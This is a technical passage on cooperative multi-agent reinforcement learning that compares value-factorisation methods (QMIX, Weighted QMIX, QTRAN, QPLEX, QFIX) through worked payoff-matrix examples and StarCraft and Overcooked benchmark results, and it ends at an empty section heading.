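QMIX cannot represent a game in which an agent's ranking of its own actions depends on what its teammates do at the same time. Changing the 0 in the table above to a 2 creates such a game, because agent 1 now prefers A when agent 2 plays A, and B when agent 2 plays B. The best monotonic fit gives 8 to (B, B) and 1.33 to the other three pairs, so the agents still choose correctly. The left-or-right game, where the agents must match, has several equally good fits. One gives 1 to (left, left) and 1/3 to the other pairs, and another does the same for (right, right). The agents match under either of these fits.

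QMIX's ELU mixer also cannot approximate every monotonic function, although Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues state that it can with enough hidden units. The slope of ELU never decreases and the mixing weights are non-negative, so raising one agent's utility can never weaken the effect of raising another's. If repairs are free for the machine that needs only one of its two pumps, the team earns 0 when neither agent repairs and 10 otherwise. These rewards are monotonic because repairing never hurts, but the mixer cannot represent them because a second repair adds nothing after the first. Its best fit is the same as the best sum of utilities, which gives 2.5 for no repairs, 7.5 for one and 12.5 for two.

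Partial observability also limits monotonic mixing, because each agent ranks its actions using only its own history. The hypernetworks receive the true state, but the mixer cannot use it to reverse that ranking.

To test QMIX on larger problems, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues introduced the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of 14 battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is within that unit's sight range, while the game's built-in program controls the enemy. Averaged over all 14 scenarios, QMIX won a higher percentage of test battles than independent Q-learning, VDN and COMA, and at its best point in training it led on eight scenarios. QMIX differs from VDN both in its non-linear mixer and in its use of the global state, and in ablations it needed both to do well consistently.

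### Relative overgeneralisation

In the game from Son and colleagues, the team earns 8 if both agents play A, −12 if only one does and 0 if neither does. VDN and QMIX agents both learned joint actions that earn 0. If an agent's teammate plays A, B and C equally often, the agent earns an average of $(8 - 12 - 12)/3 = -5.33$ for playing A and $(-12 + 0 + 0)/3 = -4$ for playing B or C. A is part of the best joint action but has the lowest average because the teammate usually plays something else. Learning to avoid a good joint action for this reason is called relative overgeneralisation. Independent learners suffer from it because they learn these averages, and VDN does too because its utilities rank the actions in the same order.

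If the teammate plays A with probability $p$, then A earns $8p - 12(1 - p)$ on average, and B or C earns $-12p$. A earns more only if $p$ is above 3/8. With three actions, uniform exploration gives $p = 1/3$, just below the threshold. With two actions it gives 1/2, which is why VDN's agents chose correctly in the two-action version of this game.

Less random exploration does not necessarily help the agents. Suppose both already prefer B and explore with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Each then plays A on one step in 60, and both play it together on one step in 3,600. The data contain almost no evidence that (A, A) is good, so the agents keep preferring B. With the same exploration, they would have kept preferring A if they had started out that way.

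Hu and colleagues trained QMIX with $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration on a version of the game in which (A, A) gives a reward of 12. QMIX learned a value of −12 for (A, A), the same value it learned for the four penalised pairs, and the team received 0. In another game, (A, A) gives 12, any pair that includes C gives 10, and the rest give 0. QMIX's agents chose C and received 10. A mixer without the monotonic constraint learned both tables correctly, and its agents received 12.

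### Two monotonic fits of the same game

QMIX can represent more than a sum, but no monotonic function can match the rewards of the 8, −12, 0 game. This limit alone does not explain why the agents choose badly, because at least two quite different monotonic tables come reasonably close to the rewards. The safe fit ranks A last for both agents. It puts −8 on the five joint actions that involve A, which is their average reward, and 0 on the other four. The risky fit ranks A first for both agents. It puts 8 on (A, A) and −6 on everything else.

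| | Both play A | One plays A | Neither plays A | Squared error | Team earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 8 | −12 | 0 | | 8 |
| Best sum | −6.22 | −4.89 | −3.56 | 455 | 0 |
| Safe monotonic fit | −8 | −8 | 0 | 320 | 0 |
| Risky monotonic fit | 8 | −6 | −6 | 288 | 8 |
| QMIX trained by Son and colleagues | −8.08 | −8.08 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 320 | 0 |

The risky fit is faithful, and its squared error, summed over all nine joint actions, is the smallest of any monotonic table. QMIX can therefore represent the right choice in this game, and would do so if training reached the minimum of its loss. But the network that Son and colleagues trained ended up almost exactly at the safe fit, even though exploration was completely random and covered every joint action equally often.

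Training most likely settles on the worse fit because of the path it takes. At the start, each agent's utilities are close together, so the mixer behaves almost like a weighted sum. A's average payoff is −5.33, against −4 for B and C, so A falls to the bottom of both agents' rankings, and the error then falls to 320. To reach the risky fit, A would have to return to the top of both rankings. On the way, agent 1's utility for A must at some point equal its utility for B or C. $Q_{tot}$ then has identical rows for the two actions, and no single row can fit both (8, −12, −12) and (−12, 0, 0) with a squared error below 344. Gradient descent lowers the error in small steps, so it does not climb from 320 to at least 344 to reach the risky fit's 288.

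*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) incorrectly presents a table with −12 on all five joint actions involving A as the best monotonic fit. The table is wrong by 20 on (A, A), so its squared error is 400, more than either fit above.

With a harsher penalty, the best fit leads to the wrong choice. If the team loses 20 when only one agent plays A, the safe fit assigns −14.4 to the five joint actions that include A and has an error of about 627. The risky fit assigns −10 to eight joint actions and has an error of 800. Even perfect optimisation on uniform data would then lead the agents to avoid A. The best fit changes at a penalty of about 13.8, so the penalty in the original game is just low enough for the best fit to give the correct choice.

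Another experiment by Son and colleagues shows that the performance of VDN and QMIX depends on how the training data are collected. Ten agents each choose how much of a resource to use, and the reward peaks when their total is close to a target. When random exploration declined during training, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN all found the best total. With fully random exploration throughout, QTRAN did about as well as before, but VDN and QMIX did much worse. Declining exploration had concentrated the data around one good solution, where a restricted mixer is accurate enough. This helps only if the data concentrate near the best solution. When Son and colleagues added a second peak that was easier to reach but worth only half as much, VDN and QMIX learned only a suboptimal policy.

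### Weighted QMIX

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues treat QMIX as two repeated steps. It computes a target for every joint action, and then replaces the table of targets with the monotonic table closest to it. In an idealised version of the second step, every joint action counts equally. But the agents only need the best joint action to have the highest value. Weighted QMIX therefore minimises a weighted error,

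$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}} w(s, \mathbf{a})\,\big(Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a})\big)^2$$

Here $Q$ is the table of targets. In the central weighting, $w$ is 1 for the best joint action and a constant $\alpha$, at most 1, for all the others. In the game with a penalty of 20, $\alpha = 0.5$ is small enough that the best fit now leads both agents to A. Any fit that ranks A last has a weighted error of at least about 523, while the risky fit has a weighted error of 400.

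The optimistic weighting sets $w = 1$ wherever $Q_{tot}$ is below the target and $w = \alpha$ elsewhere, so it does not require knowing which joint action is best. In the safe fit for the same game, $Q_{tot}$ is 22.4 too low for (A, A) and 5.6 too high for the penalised pairs, so the error on (A, A) keeps its full weight while the errors on the penalised pairs are scaled down by $\alpha$.

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues prove that for both weightings there is an $\alpha$ above zero that makes $Q_{tot}$ largest at the truly best joint action. The argument compares two errors. If $Q_{tot}$ ranks the best joint action first, it can match that value exactly, and all remaining errors carry the weight $\alpha$. If $Q_{tot}$ ranks another joint action first, it must underestimate the best one by at least $\Delta$, the gap between the best and second-best values, and that error carries full weight.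 For a one-step game with $N$ joint actions whose rewards span a range $R$, the first error is always the smaller one when

$$\alpha < \frac{\Delta^2}{R^2 N}$$

In the game with a penalty of 20, this requires $\alpha$ below 0.009, far stricter than necessary. The bound also shrinks exponentially with the number of agents, to about one in 1.7 million with eight agents and six actions each. The theorem shows that weighting can work in principle, but the values that worked in the experiments, 0.1 on a predator–prey task and 0.5 or 0.75 on StarCraft battles, are above the range it covers. Performance dropped considerably when $\alpha$ was too low.

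The weighting needs good estimates of the joint values, and a monotonic $Q_{tot}$ cannot supply them. Weighted QMIX therefore trains a central critic $\hat{Q}$ as well. The critic has its own agent networks and a mixer with no sign constraint on its weights, and it takes the global state as a direct input. A training step works as follows:

1. The agents' utilities pick the greedy joint action at the next step, which is cheap because $Q_{tot}$ is monotonic.
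2. The critic estimates the value of that joint action, and the target is $y = r + \gamma \hat{Q}$.
3. The critic learns to match $y$ with ordinary squared error.
4. $Q_{tot}$ learns to match the same $y$ with the weighted error.

The critic can thus represent values that are not monotonic, while the agents still choose their actions separately. Finding the critic's best joint action would require searching every joint action, so the practical central weighting instead gives full weight to a joint action if it is the agents' current greedy one, or if its target is higher than the critic's value for the greedy one.

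The theory also assumes that every agent observes the full state, that tables store all values, and that each update covers every joint action. Under full observability, some deterministic joint policy is always optimal, and separate utilities can express it. Under partial observability, separate utilities may be unable to express the optimal joint policy, as when one agent must name the result of a coin toss that only the other saw, and no weighting can fix this. Tao and colleagues also present a game in which the best joint action is not a stable point of Weighted QMIX for any $\alpha$, so training can move away from it even after reaching it.

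Both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the predator–prey task, which plain QMIX could not. On StarCraft, the clearest gain was robustness to exploration. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues lowered $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0.05 over a million steps instead of the usual 50,000. This fills the replay buffer with poor joint actions, and plain QMIX uses its limited flexibility to fit them. On two of the easier battles, both weighted versions clearly beat all the baselines under this schedule. On a battle with 24 agents, they won under both schedules, while QMIX failed under the longer one.

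Weighted QMIX did not always outperform plain QMIX. On corridor, a difficult battle, only plain QMIX with long exploration won any games at first. Weighted QMIX improved a great deal after the researchers changed the critic's architecture. In ablations on the predator–prey task, the critic and the weighting each failed without the other.

### Exploring optimistically

The weighting can also come from the data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a method that trains on sampled experience minimises approximately

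$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}} \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h})\,\big(Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - y\big)^2$$

where $\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h})$ is the probability that the agents take joint action $\mathbf{a}$ while collecting data. How often the agents try a joint action therefore acts as its weight. Weighted QMIX changes the loss and leaves the exploration alone, whereas Zhang and colleagues do the reverse and make the agents try promising actions more often.

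Each agent gets a second network that estimates the highest return its action can lead to, instead of the average. In the idealised version, the estimate $f_i(a_i)$ changes only when a return $r_i$ exceeds it:

$$f_i(a_i) \leftarrow f_i(a_i) + \eta\,\big(r_i - f_i(a_i)\big) \quad \text{if } r_i > f_i(a_i)$$

The step size $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. In the 8, −12, 0 game, the low rewards that A earns when a partner plays B or C no longer lower the estimate for A. Zhang and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the highest achievable return if the teammates play their parts of the best joint action with positive probability.

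The team receives only a total reward, so in practice the method sums the optimistic networks' estimates, as in VDN, and trains the sum towards the team's target. When the sum is above the target, the error gets a small weight instead of zero, because the target is an estimate and may be wrong. With probability $1 - \varepsilon$, an agent takes its ordinary greedy action. Otherwise, it samples an action, with higher probabilities for those with higher optimistic estimates. Early in training these probabilities are nearly uniform, since the optimistic networks are not yet reliable. After training, the agents use only their ordinary utilities.

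Zhang and colleagues tested this on the same game, with every action chosen by exploration. Plain QMIX again learned the safe fit, with −7.76 for all five joint actions involving A. QMIX with optimistic exploration learned 7.8 for (A, A) and between −6.1 and −6.4 for the others, close to the risky fit, and its agents earned 8. Optimistic exploration also worked for VDN, which learned 7.8 for (A, A), about 0 when one agent plays A and about −8 when neither does. These values are still far off for most of the table, but they rank the best joint action first. With optimistic exploration, QMIX and VDN still succeeded when the researchers lowered the reward for (A, A) from 8 to 4, as did both versions of Weighted QMIX.

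QMIX with optimistic exploration also solved a predator–prey task on which plain QMIX learned to do nothing. On six StarCraft battles with long exploration, its final win rates matched or exceeded those of VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and both versions of Weighted QMIX, and it usually learned faster. In one battle, the team has a Colossus, a powerful but vulnerable unit that does best when it moves away between attacks. Moving earns no immediate reward, and 500,000 steps into training the ordinary utilities still gave it far too low a value. The optimistic network gave it a high value, so the agent kept trying it.

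The StarCraft comparison with plain QMIX does not isolate the effect of exploration, because the optimistic version also computes its targets with an unrestricted critic like the one in Weighted QMIX. But when the researchers compared exploration methods within QMIX on two battles, optimistic exploration did better than ordinary $\varepsilon$-greedy, added noise or a curiosity bonus.

Optimistic estimates can be too high when rewards are random. If an action gives a reward of 20 once in a hundred tries and nothing otherwise, the idealised estimate drifts towards 20, although the action is worth 0.2 on average. In Zhang and colleagues' method, this error wastes exploration, but the utilities that the agents finally act on are still trained on average returns. The optimistic version of Weighted QMIX is more vulnerable to this error because it gives extra weight to high targets when training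 those utilities, so a rare high reward can directly raise the value of a poor action.

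## Mixers that can represent every IGM-consistent value

A monotonic mixer always satisfies IGM, but so do many joint values that no monotonic mixer can represent. In the 8, −12, 0 game, for example, the agents' separate choices maximise the true rewards if both rank A first, yet no monotonic function reproduces the table. A method is IGM-complete if it can represent every joint value that satisfies IGM for some set of agent utilities, and no others. QTRAN (2019) was meant to achieve this through extra training losses, while QPLEX (2020) and QFIX (2025) build IGM into the mixer.

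### QTRAN's two joint values

QTRAN's $Q_{tot}$ is unrestricted, and the sum of the agents' utilities only has to peak at the same joint action. Let $\bar{a}_i$ be agent $i$'s greedy action and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ the joint action that these form. Son and colleagues prove that the utilities satisfy IGM if

$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + V(\mathbf{h}) - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } \mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{a}} \\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

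The offset $V(\mathbf{h})$ depends on all the agents' histories but not on their actions. Each utility depends on only one agent's history, so the sum of the utilities alone cannot always match the value of the best joint action. If every agent observes the full state, the offset can be zero.

Under this condition, the sum plus $V$ touches $Q_{tot}$ at the greedy joint action and never lies below it anywhere else. The sum is also largest at $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$, because each agent has picked its highest utility. Therefore

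$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \bar{\mathbf{a}}) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, \bar{a}_i) + V(\mathbf{h}) \;\ge\; \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + V(\mathbf{h}) \;\ge\; Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$$

Nothing in the network enforces the condition, so Son and colleagues add two losses to the usual temporal-difference loss:

$$L_{td} = \big(Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - y\big)^2, \qquad y = r + \gamma\, Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', \bar{\mathbf{a}}')$$

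$$L_{opt} = \Big(\sum_i Q_i(h_i, \bar{a}_i) + V(\mathbf{h}) - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \bar{\mathbf{a}})\Big)^2$$

$$L_{nopt} = \Big(\min\Big[\sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + V(\mathbf{h}) - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}),\ 0\Big]\Big)^2$$

The total loss is $L_{td} + \lambda_{opt} L_{opt} + \lambda_{nopt} L_{nopt}$, where the two $\lambda$ are fixed weights. A target network computes $y$. The two added losses treat $Q_{tot}$ as fixed, so they change only the utilities and $V$. $L_{opt}$ penalises any difference between $Q_{tot}$ and the sum of the utilities and $V$ at the greedy joint action. $L_{nopt}$ penalises this sum only where it falls below $Q_{tot}$.

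This one-sided penalty lets QTRAN solve the 8, −12, 0 game. Suppose both agents currently prefer B. $L_{opt}$ pulls the sum for (B, B) towards 0, while $L_{nopt}$ pushes the sum for (A, A) up towards 8. The two losses cannot both reach zero while B is greedy, because the sum is then largest at (B, B) and cannot be 0 there and 8 at (A, A). The utilities for A therefore rise until A becomes the greedy action. The pairs with payoff −12 do not counteract this rise, because $L_{nopt}$ does not penalise sums above −12, whereas in VDN those payoffs pull A's utility down.

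### Why IGM holds only approximately

The condition guarantees IGM only if both added losses are zero for every joint action. Training makes them small on average, and it evaluates $L_{nopt}$ only on joint actions that the agents have tried. If the agents rarely try a good joint action, its $Q_{tot}$ can stay above the sum without adding much to the loss. The greedy joint action then does not maximise $Q_{tot}$. The target $y$ also understates the best value available at the next step, because it uses the value of the agents' greedy joint action there.

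The loss can also be zero when the sum is far above $Q_{tot}$. In the game above, the sum for (A, B) was 6.13, about 18 higher than the −12.02 that $Q_{tot}$ had learned, but this gap added nothing to the loss. Son and colleagues warn that training can become unstable when the sum for a bad joint action is almost as high as the sum for the best one.

A second version, QTRAN-alt, therefore uses a stricter condition. For each agent $i$ and any fixed actions of its teammates, the sum plus $V$ must equal $Q_{tot}$ for at least one of agent $i$'s actions. To check this with little computation, each agent has a network that outputs $Q_{tot}$ for all of its own actions at once, given its teammates' actions, much like COMA's critic. In a game with 21 actions per agent, both versions found the best joint action, but the original gave nearly every joint action a value close to the maximum. QTRAN-alt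 separated good and bad joint actions more clearly.

The stricter condition still permits some large errors. In the 8, −12, 0 game, agent 2's gap is zero at A when agent 1 plays A, and agent 1's gap is nearly zero at B when agent 2 plays B. The condition therefore allows the value of 6.13 for (A, B).

### The dispute over what QTRAN covers

Son and colleagues present QTRAN as able to factorise any factorisable task, and their later paper *QTRAN++* (2020) describes QTRAN as learning the largest class of joint values of any method up to then. Amato disagrees, because he reads the proofs as showing that QTRAN's condition implies IGM, but not that QTRAN can represent every joint value that satisfies IGM. Baisero and colleagues raise a related objection to the claim that the condition is also necessary for IGM.

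The disagreement comes from the scale of the utilities. Suppose $Q_{tot}$ equals the exact rewards of the 8, −12, 0 game, and both agents have a utility of 0 for A and −10 for B and C. IGM holds, because both agents choose A. But with $V = 8$, the sum plus $V$ for (B, B) is −12, which is below the true 0, so QTRAN's condition fails. Multiplying the utilities by 0.4 satisfies the condition, because the sum plus $V$ is then 0 for (B, B) and 4 for (A, B), and neither is below the true reward.

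Son and colleagues' proof relies on this kind of rescaling. If some utilities satisfy IGM for a joint value, multiplying them by a small enough positive number makes the condition hold without changing the agents' choices. Baisero and colleagues object that this shows only that a suitable rescaling exists, whereas IGM holds under every positive rescaling.

Both claims are correct, but they concern different classes. QTRAN's condition excludes some combinations of utilities and joint value that satisfy IGM, including the one with −10. In a finite task, the rescaling argument still covers every joint value that satisfies IGM with at least one set of utilities. The argument requires the gap between the best joint actions and the rest to stay above some positive number across all joint histories. With infinitely many histories, the gap can shrink towards zero, and there may be no single rescaling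 small enough for all of them.

QTRAN is not fully IGM-complete, because its unrestricted network can also represent joint values that violate IGM. Only its training losses penalize these violations.

### QTRAN's experiments

Son and colleagues trained VDN, QMIX and QTRAN on 310 random one-step games with two agents, three actions each and rewards between 0 and 1. Exploration was completely random, so the games mainly tested what each method could represent. QTRAN found the best joint action in all 310 games. VDN and QMIX both found it in 114, and in another 177 they did equally well as each other but worse than QTRAN. QMIX beat VDN in 14 of the remaining 19 games and lost to it in 5.

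They then tested a predator–prey task that lasts 100 steps. The team earns 1 when at least two predators catch a prey together and loses $P$ when one catches it alone. Two predators hunted one prey on a 5-by-5 grid, or four hunted two on a 7-by-7 grid, with $P$ set to 0.5, 1 or 1.5. At the lowest penalty, all three methods learned to hunt, though VDN and QMIX took longer than QTRAN. With four predators and a higher penalty, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. QTRAN did better, but at the highest penalty the original version had not earned a positive reward by the end of training at 10 million steps. QTRAN-alt's score was rising by then.

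These games suit QTRAN because they penalize the errors that a sum or a monotonic mixer makes. On StarCraft battles, several other groups found that QTRAN did worse than QMIX. In *QTRAN++*, Son and colleagues accept this result and attribute part of it to QTRAN's one-sided loss. When the sum is too high everywhere, QTRAN lowers it only at the greedy joint action.

QTRAN++ adds an upper limit, so that the decomposed value of a worse joint action must also stay below $Q_{tot}(\bar{\mathbf{a}})$. If the agents try a joint action whose $Q_{tot}$ is at least as high as that of the greedy one, its decomposed value must equal its $Q_{tot}$, which pushes the utilities towards the better choice. QTRAN++ also lets $Q_{tot}$ move towards the decomposed value, and replaces the plain sum with monotonic mixers. It reportedly outperformed five earlier methods on all ten SMAC scenarios tested. Because QTRAN++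 changes both the losses and the networks, we can't conclude from these results that the original QTRAN design works well.

### QPLEX and advantages

QPLEX enforces IGM through the form of its mixer, which works with advantages. Agent $i$'s advantage $A_i(h_i, a_i)$ is the utility of $a_i$ minus $V_i(h_i)$, the agent's highest utility at its current history, so it is 0 for the agent's best action and negative for every worse one. The joint value splits in the same way into $V(\mathbf{h}) = \max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ and a joint advantage $A(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - V(\mathbf{h})$. Subtracting a maximum does not change which action is best, so IGM is equivalent to requiring that the joint actions that maximise $A$ are those in which every agent maximises its own $A_i$.

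The mixer builds $Q_{tot}$ in three steps:

1. It splits each agent's utilities into $V_i$ and $A_i$.
2. It rescales both with a positive weight $w_i(\mathbf{h})$ and adds a bias $b_i(\mathbf{h})$ to the value part. These come from networks that see all the agents' histories.
3. It adds up the value parts, and adds the advantages after multiplying each by a second positive weight $\lambda_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$.

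The result is

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i \Big[ w_i(\mathbf{h})\, V_i(h_i) + b_i(\mathbf{h}) + \lambda_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, w_i(\mathbf{h})\, A_i(h_i, a_i) \Big]$$

If every agent takes one of its best actions, all the advantages are 0 and $Q_{tot}$ equals the value part. If any agent takes a worse action, at least one advantage is negative, and the positive weights keep it negative, so $Q_{tot}$ falls below the value part. IGM therefore holds whatever values the networks produce, as long as the weights are positive.

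QPLEX gets its flexibility from $\lambda_i$, which depends on the whole joint action, so a worse action by agent 1 can reduce $Q_{tot}$ by a lot or a little depending on what agent 2 does. QMIX is less flexible because lowering an agent's utility can never raise $Q_{tot}$.

To match a given joint value, QPLEX can divide each joint action's shortfall from the maximum equally among the agents that did not take their best action, and set their $\lambda_i$ to produce those shares. For example, the 8, −12, 0 game can have utilities of 0 for A and −1 for B and C, a value part of 8 and every $w_i$ equal to 1. For (A, B), only agent 2 deviates, and $\lambda_2 = 20$ gives $8 - 20 = -12$. For (B, B), both agents deviate, and $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 4$ gives $8 - 4 - 4 = 0$. Baisero and colleagues print a formula for these weights that divides by the total number of agents instead, which would give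 (A, B) a value of −2 rather than −12.

They also correct a technical point in the claim that QPLEX is IGM-complete, though the correction makes no practical difference. The original argument relied on a theorem about networks approximating continuous functions, but the required $\lambda_i$ can be discontinuous. A weaker theorem covers measurable functions, a class that leaves out only pathological cases.

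The QPLEX paper reports that the method significantly outperformed the best earlier methods in StarCraft II battles, both when the agents collected their own experience during training and when they learned from data collected in advance. Unlike QTRAN, QPLEX combined a broad class of joint values with strong results on a complex benchmark.

### The whole class in one formula

QPLEX multiplies each advantage by two positive weights, $w_i$ and $\lambda_i$, although one would be enough. Baisero and colleagues investigated which parts of the formula make it IGM-complete, and first found a gap in the condition stated in the QPLEX paper.

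That condition requires every advantage, joint and individual, to be 0 for the best joint actions. For all other joint actions, the joint advantage must be negative, but the individual advantages need only be 0 or less. In the left-or-right game, suppose $Q_{tot}$ is 1 for (left, left) and 0 for everything else, and both agents value left and right equally. All the individual advantages are 0, so the condition holds, but the agents may pick (left, right), which is not the best joint action. The example also satisfies QTRAN's condition if $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ is (left, left) and $V$ is 1.

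The mistake is only in the stated condition. QPLEX's own formula cannot produce this example, because $Q_{tot}$ always reaches its maximum when all the advantages are 0. The corrected condition is that the joint advantage is 0 exactly when every individual advantage is 0. Writing $u_i$ for agent $i$'s advantage $A_i(h_i, a_i)$, Baisero and colleagues turn this into a formula for the whole class:

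$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, f(u_1, \dots, u_N) + b(\mathbf{h})$$

Here $w$ is any positive function, $b$ is any function of the joint history, and $f$ is never positive and equals 0 only when every $u_i$ is 0. The sum of the advantages is the simplest choice of $f$.

Every function of this form satisfies IGM. When all the agents take their best actions, $f$ is 0 and $Q_{tot}$ equals $b(\mathbf{h})$. When any agent does not, $f$ is negative, and because $w$ is positive, $Q_{tot}$ is less than $b(\mathbf{h})$.

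Every joint value that satisfies IGM also has this form. Given such a $Q_{tot}$ and its utilities, set

$$b(\mathbf{h}) = V(\mathbf{h}), \qquad w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \frac{A(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})}{f(u_1, \dots, u_N)} \quad \text{wherever } f \neq 0$$

Then $w f + b$ equals $A + V$, which is $Q_{tot}$. We still need to show that $w$ is positive. If $f$ is not 0, some agent has a negative advantage. By IGM, the joint action is then not a best one, so the joint advantage is negative too, and $w$ is positive because it is the ratio of two negative numbers. Where $f$ is 0, $w$ has no effect and can be any positive number.

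The 8, −12, 0 game shows the formula at work. Let each agent's advantage be 0 for A and −1 for B and C, let $f$ be the sum, and set $b = 8$:

| Joint action | $u_1 + u_2$ | $w$ | $Q_{tot} = w(u_1 + u_2) + 8$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 0 | any positive number | 8 | 8 |
| Only one plays A | −1 | 20 | −12 | −12 |
| Neither plays A | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The fit is exact. When a second agent also switches away from A, the sum of advantages falls from −1 to −2, but $Q_{tot}$ rises from −12 to 0. A monotonic mixer cannot represent this, but here $w$ drops from 20 to 4, which more than makes up for the lower sum.

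The formula also rules out the opposite failure, in which an unrestricted mixer fits every reward but the agents' utilities favour C. If both agents rank C first, then (C, C) has value $b$, and no positive $w$ can give (A, A) a higher value. The joint value can therefore be exact only if the agents choose correctly, although training can still end in an inexact fit where they choose wrongly.

### From the formula to QFIX

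QFIX uses the formula to extend an existing mixer. The extra layer takes the joint advantage that VDN or QMIX computes, multiplies it by $w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ and adds $b(\mathbf{h})$. Small feed-forward networks output $w$ and $b$. Applied to VDN, this gives QFIX-sum:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \sum_i A_i(h_i, a_i) + b(\mathbf{h})$$

QFIX-mono does the same to QMIX. Its joint advantage is the mixer's output for the chosen actions minus the mixer's output for the greedy actions. The guarantee requires this difference to be zero only when every agent takes a best action, so the mixer must strictly increase with each utility. If one of QMIX's weights reaches zero, an agent's inferior actions can tie with its best one. QFIX-lin gives each agent its own weight, as QPLEX does, but drops QPLEX's other transformations.

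In the experiments, Baisero and colleagues used an additive version called Q+FIX, which can represent the same joint values:

$$Q_{tot} = Q_{base} + w\, A_{base} + b, \qquad w > -1$$

$Q_{base}$ and $A_{base}$ are the joint value and joint advantage of the original mixer. Setting $w$ and $b$ to 0 recovers that mixer, so the layer only has to learn a correction.

Training stops gradients from flowing through $A_{base}$, as in QPLEX, so each utility in Q+FIX-sum receives the same gradient as in VDN, except that the shared error compares the target with the corrected $Q_{tot}$. In the 8, −12, 0 game, the weight $w$ can account for the −12 at (A, B), whereas VDN would have to lower the utilities to fit it.

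If gradients did flow through $A_{base}$, the action-dependent part of each agent's update would carry a factor of $w + 1$. Near $w = -1$, the update would barely depend on the action, and at very large $w$, the action-dependent part would dominate the update. Baisero and colleagues suggest this as a reason why stopping the gradient improves performance, but say that nobody fully understands the effect. With the gradient stopped, the update no longer follows the true gradient of the loss, so we can infer little about where training ends up from IGM-completeness alone.

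### QFIX on SMACv2 and Overcooked

Baisero and colleagues compared VDN, QMIX, QPLEX and the three Q+FIX variants on SMACv2, a successor to SMAC that picks each team's unit types at random. They used nine scenarios, combining StarCraft's three races with teams of 5, 10 and 20 units, and trained each method five times per scenario.

VDN was not competitive overall. QMIX sometimes learned quickly at first, but in six scenarios it ended below the best methods. QPLEX earned high returns in four scenarios and did poorly in three. In the other two its training was unstable, and in one its return dropped sharply after about nine million steps. The Q+FIX variants matched or exceeded QPLEX overall and avoided these collapses. Their lead shrank but remained when the average excluded the best and worst quarters of the runs. Q+FIX-sum was the only method for which a randomly chosen run was significantly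 more likely than not to beat a randomly chosen run of each other method.

Q+FIX-sum and Q+FIX-lin also had by far the smallest mixers of the methods that train one:

| Mixer parameters (Protoss teams) | 5 units | 10 units | 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 38,000 | 83,000 | 201,000 |
| QPLEX | 135,000 | 326,000 | 882,000 |
| Q+FIX-sum | 20,000 | 50,000 | 138,000 |
| Q+FIX-mono | 54,000 | 180,000 | 743,000 |
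| Q+FIX-lin | 21,000 | 51,000 | 140,000 |

Q+FIX-mono has more parameters than QMIX, which might have explained its advantage. To test this, the researchers trained a QMIX with 166,000 mixer parameters and a Q+FIX-mono with only 29,000 for the five-unit Protoss team, and scaled both up for larger teams. The larger QMIX did no better than the ordinary one, and the smaller Q+FIX-mono did about as well as the full version, so the advantage came from the form of the mixer rather than its size.

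The ranking of the older methods is less certain because it depends on the measure. Ranked by return, which the methods learn to maximise, QPLEX came first, followed by QMIX and then VDN. But QPLEX won the smallest share of battles, with VDN and QMIX about level. Q+FIX led on both measures. In these tests, the weights of QPLEX and Q+FIX depended on the state and the joint action but not on the agents' histories, so neither method was strictly IGM-complete. Both could still represent joint values that a monotonic mixer cannot.

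The second benchmark was Overcooked, in which two agents prepare meals together in a small kitchen. The researchers trained each method 20 times on each of five kitchen layouts. A Q+FIX variant did best on every layout, and its lead over independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX was statistically significant on four of them. The software they used had no version of QPLEX, so the Overcooked results don't include a comparison between QPLEX and Q+FIX.

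QMIX did worse than the simpler VDN on some Overcooked layouts. Baisero and colleagues suggest this is because the cooks can finish meals while acting fairly independently, which favours simple methods. Q+FIX-mono beat Q+FIX-sum on the three hardest layouts, whereas on SMACv2 the two were close, with Q+FIX-sum slightly ahead. In theory the two variants can represent the same joint values, so the gap on Overcooked most likely comes from how they learn.

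## Whether training reaches a faithful decomposition

Training may fail to find the right joint value even when the mixer can represent it. QMIX can represent a faithful decomposition of the 8, −12, 0 game, but training produced an unfaithful one. Two bodies of theory seem to conflict on whether IGM-complete mixers have this problem. One proves that they always reach the true values, while the other identifies joint actions at which they get stuck.

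### Fitted Q-iteration

Wang, Ren and colleagues model training as fitted Q-iteration, which they also use to derive their formula for VDN's credit. Each iteration uses the current $Q_{tot}$ to compute targets for a fixed dataset, then picks the joint value function that best fits them among those the mixer can represent.

If the mixer could represent any joint value function, this fit would reproduce the average targets exactly, and the values would converge from any starting point because the update is a contraction. If two joint value functions differ by at most $d$ anywhere, they differ by at most $\gamma d$ after one round. A restricted mixer cannot match every target, and its best fit may increase the differences that the discount has just reduced.

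### How a sum can diverge

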